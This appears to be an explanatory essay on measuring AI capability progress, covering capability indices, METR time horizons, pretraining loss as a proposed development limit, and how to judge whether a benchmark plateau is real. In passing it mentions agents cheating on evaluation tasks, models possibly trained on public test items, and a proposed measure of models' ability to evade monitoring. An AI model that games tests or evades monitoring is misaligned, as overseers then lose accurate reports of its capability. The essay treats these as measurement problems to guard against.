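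On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65. The most capable models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. New benchmarks became harder over the same period. On a benchmark where GPT-4 would score 50%, GPT-5 would score 74% if the benchmark's slope were 1 and 96% if the slope were 3.

Ho and colleagues checked their estimates in several ways. Their ranking of models broadly matched users' experience. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the expected scores accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in the actual scores. That figure somewhat overstates the method's accuracy, because the estimates were fitted to those same scores.

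A stronger check used METR's time horizons, which were not part of the fit. The researchers estimated the relation between the capabilities and the time horizons for about 60% of the models, then tested it on the rest. The capabilities explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The index therefore contains information that a typical single benchmark lacks.

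The difficulties of the newest benchmarks are much less certain, and Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates them. Few models have taken these benchmarks, and most of those scored close to zero. At such low scores, a very hard benchmark with a gentle slope looks the same as a less hard one with a steep slope. If a model scores 2%, for example, the benchmark could be 3.9 units above it with a slope of 1, or 1.9 units above it with a slope of 2. A model one unit better would score 5% in the first case and 13% in the second. Only higher scores can distinguish the two cases, so the estimated difficulty of a new benchmark isn't a reliable way to predict when models will solve it.

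### How laboratories use the index

Google DeepMind funded the original study, and two of its researchers helped write it. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary of Anthropic's method, describes the company's own version, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and adds Epoch AI's public data. Few scores connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's values aren't directly comparable with the published index.

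Such an index lets a company estimate a new model's capability from whichever benchmarks the company has run, and keep measuring progress after its older benchmarks have saturated.

Anthropic also uses its version to look for acceleration. It splits the trend at an earlier model, fits a straight line to each part and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio above 1 suggests that progress has sped up, but it can also result from chance or from choosing the split after seeing the data.

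Ho and colleagues tested a similar method on simulated data. When they doubled the simulated rate of progress, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that contained none. They recommend it as a prompt for further investigation, not as proof.

### One number for many skills

Claude models have uneven strengths, which is a problem for an index that gives each model a single number. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general index with versions built only from benchmarks in one field. Across most generations, Claude models ranked higher on the software engineering index than on the general one, and lower on the mathematics index. The gap in mathematics may be closing, since the mathematics values for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within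 one point of their general values.

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. One closely resembles the general index. He called the other "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

If models are better at some skills than others, changing the mix of benchmarks can distort a capability index. In a simplified example, an index averages a model's capability over the available benchmarks, which test either coding or vision. A model with a capability of 2 in coding and 0 in vision gets 1.0 if half of the benchmarks test coding and 1.5 if three-quarters do. A series of models that didn't improve would appear to gain half a unit as coding benchmarks became more common. If vision benchmarks became more common instead, real progress in coding might not show up in the index.

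The mix also depends on arbitrary choices. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives its questions about twice the weight, even though no model has answered anything new. Using results for individual questions would remove this problem, but many benchmarks don't publish them, so Ho and colleagues used overall scores.

Links between school tests can also vary across groups of pupils. When researchers linked North Carolina's mathematics test to NAEP, the link worked well for the state as a whole, but they had to adjust it by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations for different ethnic groups. Similarly, a link between AI benchmarks based mostly on one company's models may not hold for another's.

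### Long chains of comparisons

Old and new models are rarely tested on the same benchmarks, because old models fail almost every question on new benchmarks and new models solve almost every question on old ones. Comparing them requires a chain of models and benchmarks from the years between, and each link adds some error. If a chain has four links, each with an independent standard error of 0.2 units, the standard error of the whole chain is 0.4. Errors in the same direction accumulate faster, so if leaked questions add 0.2 units at every link, the total bias is 0.8.

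Tests can't always be linked. For example, NAEP couldn't link its first writing assessment, from 1969–70, to its 1984 one, so its reported trend in writing starts in 1984. With AI models, a missing link may go unnoticed, because fitting methods that penalize extreme values, as Ho and colleagues' does, can estimate a capability for every model even if no chain of shared tests connects two groups of them. The distance between the groups would then reflect the penalty instead of any evidence.

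Testers can check an apparent gain by repeating the calculation with one benchmark or a few models removed at a time. If the gain disappears without a particular benchmark, it depends on that benchmark, and testers should look there for leaks or changed conditions.

### Are the units equal?

Even perfect links between tests might not show how fast capability is growing. Gregory Lewis argued in 2026 that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. On a thermometer, a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30, but nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 on the Epoch Capabilities Index is as large an improvement as one from 140 to 150.

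Lewis's argument starts with the S-shaped curve that converts scores into capability. With a slope of 1, the curve's formula counts a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% as one unit of capability each. Researchers chose this curve because it is simple and conventional, but curves of other shapes can fit benchmark scores about as well while converting the same rises into different amounts of capability.

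Some simple algebra shows how much freedom this leaves. Let strength be e^capability and let hardness be e^difficulty. The Rasch formula then becomes

chance of solving the item = strength / (strength + hardness)

Every prediction stays the same, but the picture of progress changes completely. The table follows a model family that gains one unit of capability a year, and adds a third scale, 1 − e^(−capability), that would also fit the data equally well with a suitable formula:

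| Year | Capability | Strength | Third scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 3 | 20.1 | 0.95 |

Progress is steady on the first scale, explosive on the second and close to zero on the third. Benchmark scores can't show which description is right, because all three scales predict the same scores.

One answer is that a Rasch unit has a fixed meaning, since gaining one unit multiplies the odds of solving any item by the same amount. Lewis accepts this but thinks it solves the wrong problem. In chess, winning games is nearly the same as being good at chess, so the odds of winning are a sensible measure of ability. The odds of answering mathematics questions are only a rough guide to mathematical ability, and the relation between the two could have any shape in which higher odds still mean higher ability. The Epoch index lacks even this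 fixed unit, because its benchmarks have different slopes.

Lewis's other objection is that people design benchmarks around current models. If progress slowed but new benchmarks became better at distinguishing similar models, scores could keep rising at the usual pace. The index is meant to correct for this by estimating each benchmark's slope, but the correction works only if the benchmarks' curves differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, only the order of the models is reliable.

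The dispute matters in practice because the index seems to show an acceleration in 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of 2 that they set for detecting an acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* later examined four measures and found a clear acceleration in several of them at about the time reasoning models appeared. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

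Lewis suggests that the benchmarks may have caused the bend. Many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared in 2024, and reasoning models excel at these skills. Benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average as earlier ones, and about twice as steep without the penalty on extreme values. The penalty may therefore make the newer slopes look too gentle, which would exaggerate progress. If a benchmark's true slope is 2 and the estimate is 1.5, a real gain of one unit appears as a gain of 1.33.

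Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, and it doesn't rule out an acceleration. Reasoning models were a real advance, but a better method and new tests that suit it would have much the same effect on the index. To separate the two effects, researchers could track progress on a fixed set of benchmarks from before 2024 that had not yet saturated, though Epoch AI acknowledges that few benchmarks cover a wide enough range of models. Human working time and training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text, have their own units, but equal steps in either may not be equal steps in capability.

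### What remains without equal units

Changing the scale never changes the order of the models, so if a sound link places a new model above an old one, the new model is higher on every scale in the table. Linking can therefore show that capability rose while scores stayed flat, even if nobody can measure the gain in absolute terms. The link must be sound, because leaked anchor items or a changed mix of skills can reverse the order.

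Some comparisons of speed also don't depend on the choice of scale. If one company's models took 12 months to get from GPT-4's level to GPT-4.5's and another's took eight, then the second company covered that stretch faster. For the same reason, we can say that one model is six months behind another. Comparing speeds over different stretches requires equal units, so the claim that models improved twice as fast after 2024 as before does depend on the scale.

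Whether progress appears to have slowed depends on the scale, but two models with the same capability are equal on every scale. A flat line on a well-linked index is therefore better evidence that progress has stopped than a bend in the line is that it has slowed. In practice, the estimates always have some error, so a flat line can hide a small gain. Without equal units, nobody can say whether a hidden gain of 0.1 near the top of the scale is trivial or important.

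## Measuring against human time and training loss

A capability index estimates how hard a benchmark is from the scores of the models that took it. Two other measures of progress set difficulty without using model scores. METR rates tasks by how long people need to finish them. AI companies also measure a model's loss, which is its error in predicting a fixed set of text. A flat line on either measure can be weaker evidence of a plateau than it looks, even though better models can't make the tasks or the text harder. OpenAI's loss barely moved between 2023 and late 2025 while its models improved quickly, and METR's estimates depend more than one might expect on which tasks it uses.

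### From human hours to a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR calculates it in four steps:

1. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
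2. It gives an AI agent six attempts at each task, within limits on time and tokens, and checks the attempts for cheating.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. It finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the same shape as in the Rasch model, with an added slope. The logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty:

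chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × log₂(horizon / human time)))

When a task is as long as the horizon, the logarithm is zero and the predicted chance of success is 50%. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6. Its predicted chance is 35% on two-hour tasks and 23% on four-hour tasks. It is 80% on tasks of about 12 minutes, which is the model's 80% time horizon.

This method can reveal progress even when scores stay flat. If an older model solves half of a set of one-hour tasks and a newer model solves half of a set of four-hour tasks, both score 50%, but the horizon has risen from one hour to four.

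A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The agent's even chance of success applies to two-hour tasks overall, not to each one. METR originally estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time therefore leaves out much of what makes a task hard for a model.

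The human times also depend on METR's set-up. Its contractors lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work in a regular job, so METR thinks they probably take longer than that person would. The tasks are tidier than most paid work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

### The same models on different tasks

METR's original suite, from March 2025, had 170 tasks, on which the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the first large revision, which expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15 of the original ones. It changed the definition or human time of another 53 and left the remaining 102 unchanged. Most of the removals and changes addressed confusing instructions, scoring errors or tasks on which agents could easily cheat.

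METR then estimated the horizons of 14 models again. The table shows six of them, in minutes:

| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 |

Older models look weaker on version 1.1 than on the original suite, and newer ones look stronger. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as the first GPT-4's on the original suite and 91 times as long on version 1.1.

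The two GPT-4 estimates show that changing the tasks can create or remove a plateau. GPT-4's horizon rose by more than half between March and November 2023 on the original suite, but hardly changed on version 1.1. The estimates are too noisy to tell which suite was more accurate. For the November version, the original estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes.

Revising the suite also made recent progress look faster. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for progress since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for progress since 2024. The estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days, but METR had not rerun the models from before 2023, so both calculations used the same old estimates for them.

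METR had changed the software that runs the tests at the same time, but this made little difference. On the new suite, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If human time captured difficulty fully, new tasks would change how precise the estimates are, but would not lower them for old models and raise them for new ones, except by chance.

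### Running out of long tasks

Version 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The extra tasks still lowered the upper limit of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times the point estimate.

The estimates became less precise three weeks later, when METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit was now 5.5 times the estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes this to a shortage of tasks that were clearly too hard for the model. METR needs tasks on both sides of a 50% horizon to locate it. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

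The range from 5.3 to 66 hours spans 3.6 doublings, or almost 11 months of progress at one doubling every 89 days. METR can compare two models on the same tasks more precisely than this, because an unusually easy set of long tasks would lengthen both horizons. But when both models solve nearly every task, it is hard to tell from their results which is better.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, describes the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A plateau above 16 hours would therefore be weak evidence that models had stopped improving.

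METR updated the measure again in November 2026. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended tasks, some requiring judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

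Human time may stop measuring difficulty as tasks get longer. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since anyone could split them up. Cotra suspects that many software projects that take months are also bundles of shorter tasks. If so, a model that reliably handles two weeks of work might also handle much larger projects, and its horizon could rise sharply after a small gain in capability. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has suggested measuring how long a large team would need instead, since a team can divide up work that is merely long.

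In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of the year. By March, she had raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure a horizon that long.

### Does human time track difficulty for AI?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, drops this assumption and estimates the relation from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between two and 30 minutes of human time. Outside that range, it rises by a roughly constant amount with each doubling. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

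Suppose that tasks that take people 30 minutes are 0.2 units harder than three-minute tasks, and that five-hour tasks are 2 units harder than 30-minute ones. Models that gain one unit of capability a year would progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks in about ten weeks, but would need another two years to reach five-hour tasks. The chart would show a sudden leap followed by a sharp slowdown, even though capability rose steadily.

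The leading models seem to have crossed this easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025. On version 1.1, GPT-4o had a horizon of about five minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released nine months later, had one of about an hour. So the time horizon may exaggerate how much progress sped up in that period. Epoch AI also found a speed-up in other measures of programming and mathematics, so METR's scale probably doesn't account for all of it.

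Another question is whether one number can describe progress on easy and hard tasks alike. In METR's data, the gains seem to have moved from short tasks to long ones, as if models had become especially good at hard work. *CurveShift* finds that a Rasch model with a single rising capability reproduces most of this pattern. The following example shows how. It gives the rise in the success rate, in percentage points, when capability goes up by one unit:

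| Rise in capability | Easy tasks (difficulty −2) | Medium tasks (difficulty 0) | Hard tasks (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 15 | 23 | 7 |
| From 2 to 3 | 1 | 7 | 23 |

Both rows show the same improvement. In the second row, the model already solves nearly all the easy tasks, so most of the room for improvement is on the hard ones.

A smaller effect remained in LiveCodeBench's programming problems. The researchers estimated each model's capability from the easy and medium problems alone and used that to predict its results on the hard ones. Models released from September 2024 onwards, when OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, did better than predicted. By a cautious estimate, they solved about 25% of the hard problems instead of the predicted 18%. A test without hard problems would not have shown this extra gain of 0.4 units. The finding covers only contest programming,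 and the strongest reasoning models account for much of the gain.

The human times are also uncertain. METR treats each one as exact, even if only a few people finished the task or nobody did. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, which made the confidence intervals for the horizons 14% wider. Taking failed human attempts into account lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%, because METR averages only the successful times. If all the times were off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours.

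The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If a correction makes every human time 30% longer, horizons of one and two hours become 1.3 and 2.6 hours, and the second is still twice the first. An error that affects only long tasks would be more serious. Suppose METR's contractors on eight-hour tasks work twice as fast as those on one-hour tasks. The slower group would need 16 hours for the eight-hour tasks, so a rise in the horizon from one hour to eight would be four doublings instead of three. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

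Changing the task suite shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about 21%, a larger change than any of ErnestScribbler's adjustments made to a doubling time. The choice of tasks is therefore a bigger concern than the measurement of human times when using the chart to judge whether progress has slowed.

### Predicting text

AI companies begin by training a language model to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. This stage is pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes later and teaches the model to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures the model's prediction errors before that later training:

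loss = average of −ln(probability that the model gave to the actual next token)

If the model gave the right token a probability of 50%, the loss on that token is 0.69. At 25% it is 1.39, and at 1% it is 4.61. Researchers average these values over text held out of the training data. They also use perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A model with an average loss of 1.39 has a perplexity of 4, so it predicts about as well as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens.

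Loss avoids several problems with benchmarks. It needs no answer key, and it reflects small improvements on hard items. If a model's probability for a difficult token rises from 1% to 2%, its loss on that token falls by 0.69, but the model would probably fail a pass-or-fail test both times. Loss has a lower limit, though, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word someone writes.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and argued that AI developers should adopt loss as a shared measure (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). He wanted a common basis for safety standards and thought the need was urgent enough to justify the risk of showing competitors where OpenAI stood. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that loss has remained a useful measure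 of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Falls in loss have come with advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) reports that Pachocki also listed four weaknesses: loss is hard to compare between companies, doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, leaves out progress made after pretraining, and has an unknown lower limit.

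### Flat loss in improving models

OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out data from the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had nearly the same loss. Over part of that period, METR's time horizon (version 1.1) rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5.

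Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in December with a similar comparison. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report on the reply, lists the loss of seven models next to their values on Anthropic's own capabilities index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
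| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The three Sonnets gained ten points with almost no change in loss. GPT-4o and o3 also have nearly the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, and Lorica attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of OpenAI's four models but scores 12 points below o3.

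Loss is still somewhat informative about capability. GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scores ten points higher than GPT-4o, and its loss is 0.028 lower, which is more than a year's improvement at the earlier pace. Better pretraining and better training afterwards can both raise capability, but loss reflects only improvements in pretraining.

The index may overstate the missing progress. It comes from benchmark scores, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics problems. Epoch AI found a speed-up in those two fields but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models no external tools and which recent reinforcement learning had not targeted. This evidence is weak because Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models. If the difference is real, a broader measure than the index would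 show a smaller gain from GPT-4o to o3.

Part of OpenAI's flat line could also come from a change in units. GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 25%. If the word is two tokens, each with a probability of 50%, the average loss is 0.69 per token. If the word is one token, the loss is 1.39, though the prediction is just as good. A switch to longer tokens could therefore hide an improvement. But it can't explain why GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly equal losses, since all three split text the newer way. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggested that the curve's shape might be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the held-out dataset is small.

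Even without any such error, a fixed measure can stay flat because progress happened somewhere it doesn't cover. OpenAI kept the text the same, and pretraining loss was a useful measure of pretraining. But most of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later training.

### Loss as a limit on development

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes Pachocki's proposal as a set of common limits based on loss and other measurements. Companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

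Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool", useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit because it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, because companies can change the figure by adjusting how they train a model or format the test, and because a limit would push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress. Companies also measure loss on their own code, so Kaplan thinks outsiders can compare how fast each company's loss falls, but not the values. oaoage reports that Anthropic would rather combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

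Larsen and colleagues support the proposal as one part of a wider set of rules, but show how a company could cheat. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any token containing it, so the first Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss a subtler one.

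Since February 2026, OpenAI's loss has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast as before. Capability hasn't necessarily grown seven times as fast, because equal falls in loss may not mean equal gains in capability. If companies agreed to a limit on loss, the loss line would flatten again. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that later training alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI researcher better than any human. In that case, loss could stay at the agreed limit while capability kept rising.

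## Telling a real plateau from an apparent one

Almost any flat score can now be explained without concluding that AI has stopped improving. The items may have become harder, a website may have changed, voters may expect more, or the progress may have happened somewhere the measure doesn't cover. A sceptic can fairly object that if people who believe AI is improving can explain away every flat score like this, no result could count against their belief.

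The sceptic is right to distrust unchecked excuses for a flat score. But "capability stopped rising" is also only one possible explanation, and it needs as much checking as the others.

### Neptune and Vulcan

The philosopher of science Pierre Duhem described this problem in 1906. A theory makes predictions only together with other assumptions, such as assumptions about the instruments, so when a prediction fails, a researcher can keep the theory and blame an assumption.

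Sometimes it is right to keep a theory when observations disagree with it. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated with Newton's theory of gravity. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, attributed the difference to an unknown planet, and calculated where it had to be. In 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also disagreed slightly with Newton's theory, and Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades and never confirmed it. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity and no extra planet.

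Both proposals were respectable because astronomers could check them with a telescope. Proposing a smaller, dimmer Vulcan after each failed search would have been an evasion. Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, accepted an extra assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute. Imre Lakatos added in 1970 that a rescued theory should make new predictions, and that some of them should come true.

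"The new items are harder" is a legitimate defence if it comes with the prediction that an unchanged older model will score lower on the new items than on the old ones. The defence fails if that model scores as well on the new items.

Explanations that blame the test for a plateau are sometimes wrong. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implied that faulty problems would cap scores at about 84%, but two months later a better model scored 93.9%. In other cases, the test is responsible. When NAEP gave both versions of its reading test to similar groups of pupils, it found that most of the 1986 fall in scores came from changes to the test.

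### Five models on two versions of a test

Mercor, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI models, has published results that allow such a check. It wrote an extended version of GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, and lists scores for the same models on both versions:

| Model | Original version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
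| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Opus 5 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 on both the original and extended versions, but comparing Opus 4.8's score on the original with Opus 5's on the extended version gives an apparent drop of almost 22 points.

All five models score lower on the extended version, as expected if its tasks are harder. But if difficulty were the only difference, models that started close together would lose similar amounts and keep roughly the same order. Four of them lost 23 to 27 points, while Fable 5 lost 13 and moved from last place to first, so difficulty probably doesn't fully explain the results. The other four may have gained more from training on the public tasks or similar ones, or the new tasks may happen to suit Fable 5.

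Each of these explanations predicts a different result. If training on the public tasks helped the other four, rewording those tasks should lower their scores more than Fable 5's. Without such a check, there is no more reason to think they trained on the test than to think the test got harder. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are inadequate, so an independent replication would be useful.

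### What makes a test severe

A correct prediction is weak support for a claim unless it would probably have failed had the claim been false. The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test that meets this condition severe. Running an older model on 30 new items is not a severe test of the claim that they are harder than the old ones, because chance alone often moves a score on so few items by nine points. A nine-point drop on 1,000 new items would be much more convincing, as long as the model had not memorized the old ones.

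A test of progress is less severe when the tester searches many benchmarks for a gain. Suppose a model and its successor are equally capable, and a tester compares them on 20 benchmarks, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant gain by luck. The chance of finding at least one such gain is about 40%. If the tester reports only that benchmark, readers could mistake luck for progress.

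ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of METR's time horizons had a real chance of overturning the estimated doubling time, but it barely changed the estimate.

People who think a plateau is real should also make predictions that could prove them wrong. They can predict that last year's model will do about as well as this year's on the new items, and that more working time or better tools won't raise the newer model's score. If the test conditions are sound and those predictions come true, the usual explanations for how flat scores could hide progress no longer apply. Anyone who still thinks capability rose would need to propose a new explanation and a way to check it.

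### Capable of what?

People can agree on every score and still disagree about whether AI has progressed, because they have different tasks in mind.

One view is that progress means getting better at the tasks that matter now. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology and cybersecurity. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate because they think anyone tracking the leading models should look where those models will have the most impact. On this view, a model that improved only on work nobody needs it for any more would have made no progress.

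Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that most benchmarks use tasks that are well defined, self-contained and easy to check. People at work, however, often have to decide what needs doing, and may not agree afterwards on whether someone did it well. As AI takes on work that lasts weeks or months, Lee expects the gap between the capabilities we can measure and those we care about to grow.

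On the opposing view, improvement on old tasks still counts. A doctor who gets better at treating one disease has improved, even if another disease has since become the bigger problem. If capability depended on what people currently need, a frozen model could become less capable just because those needs changed.

Some tasks change over time by definition. "Answer these 500 questions about the news of 2024" is the same task every year, but "Answer questions about this month's news" changes every month, and a frozen model without access to the news gets worse at it. Much of the disagreement about whether a model has improved disappears once people say which kind of task they mean, because a model can improve at the fixed task while its performance on the changing one stays flat.

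Claims about which model is most capable also need to name the tasks, because the ranking can change from one kind of task to another. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. GPT-6 Astra also has the record on the mathematics version of the index, at 170, but on the software engineering version it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167.

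### Is there anything beyond the tasks?

A more radical position is that capability is only performance on particular tests. The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in 1927 that a scientific concept means no more than the operations we use to measure it. Taken strictly, this view would make it meaningless to ask whether capability rose between two different tests, since each test would define its own concept of capability.

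The history of temperature suggests that this is too strict. Mercury, alcohol and gas thermometers disagreed slightly, but physicists didn't conclude that there were three kinds of temperature. In the nineteenth century, thermodynamics gave them a definition of temperature that doesn't depend on any particular substance, so they could work out how far off each thermometer was.

AI capability has no such theory. Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that we may have to wait for one or settle for a more modest idea of capability. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, as people do on different mental tests, and this is some evidence for a common factor. But Lewis compares overall capability to being good at football, which is a messy mixture of skills with no natural scale.

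Lewis also gives an example of a harder test that may measure a different skill. The best chess programs nearly always draw with one another from the normal starting position, so those games barely separate them. Tournament organizers therefore start games from positions where one side has a moderate advantage, and see which programs can convert it or hold out against it. These games do reveal differences, but good programs would never reach such positions by themselves, and Lewis asks whether the tournaments measure more of the same skill or something other than chess.

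When a benchmark's makers replace saturated tasks with harder ones, a model can improve on the old tasks but not on the new ones. Its progress may have slowed, or the new tasks may require a skill that the old ones never measured.

To judge whether AI capability has plateaued, it is usually enough for people to name the tasks they will measure before they see the results, without settling whether general capability exists. Otherwise, believers in progress can point to whichever tasks improved and sceptics can keep moving on to tasks that models still fail, so neither claim can be refuted.

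### How much a flat score should change one's mind

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why some flat scores deserve more weight than others. The numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 30% chance that progress on a named kind of task stopped last year, and then learns that a benchmark score stayed flat. If the benchmark is fixed and the score is in the middle of the range, a flat score is likely without progress, say 80%. It isn't certain, because chance or changed test conditions can move the score of an equally capable model. With progress, a flat score is unlikely, say 10%. The new probability that progress stopped is

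(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 = 77%

On a rolling benchmark, new items can move the score even if the models haven't improved, so the chance of a flat score in that case may be only 50%. Benchmark makers tend to add harder items as models improve, so the chance of a flat score when models have improved may be 35%. The same calculation now puts the chance that a flat score reflects a real plateau at 0.15 / 0.395, or 38%.

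| | Fixed benchmark, mid-range score | Rolling benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a flat score if progress stopped | 80% | 50% |
| Chance of a flat score if progress continued | 10% | 35% |
| Probability that progress stopped, after a flat score | 77% | 38% |
| Probability that progress stopped, after any other result | 9% | 25% |

The conclusion depends on the ratio between the two chances, which is 8 for the fixed benchmark and about 1.4 for the rolling one. It also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who started at 10% would move to 47% after a flat score on the fixed benchmark and to 14% after a flat score on the rolling one.

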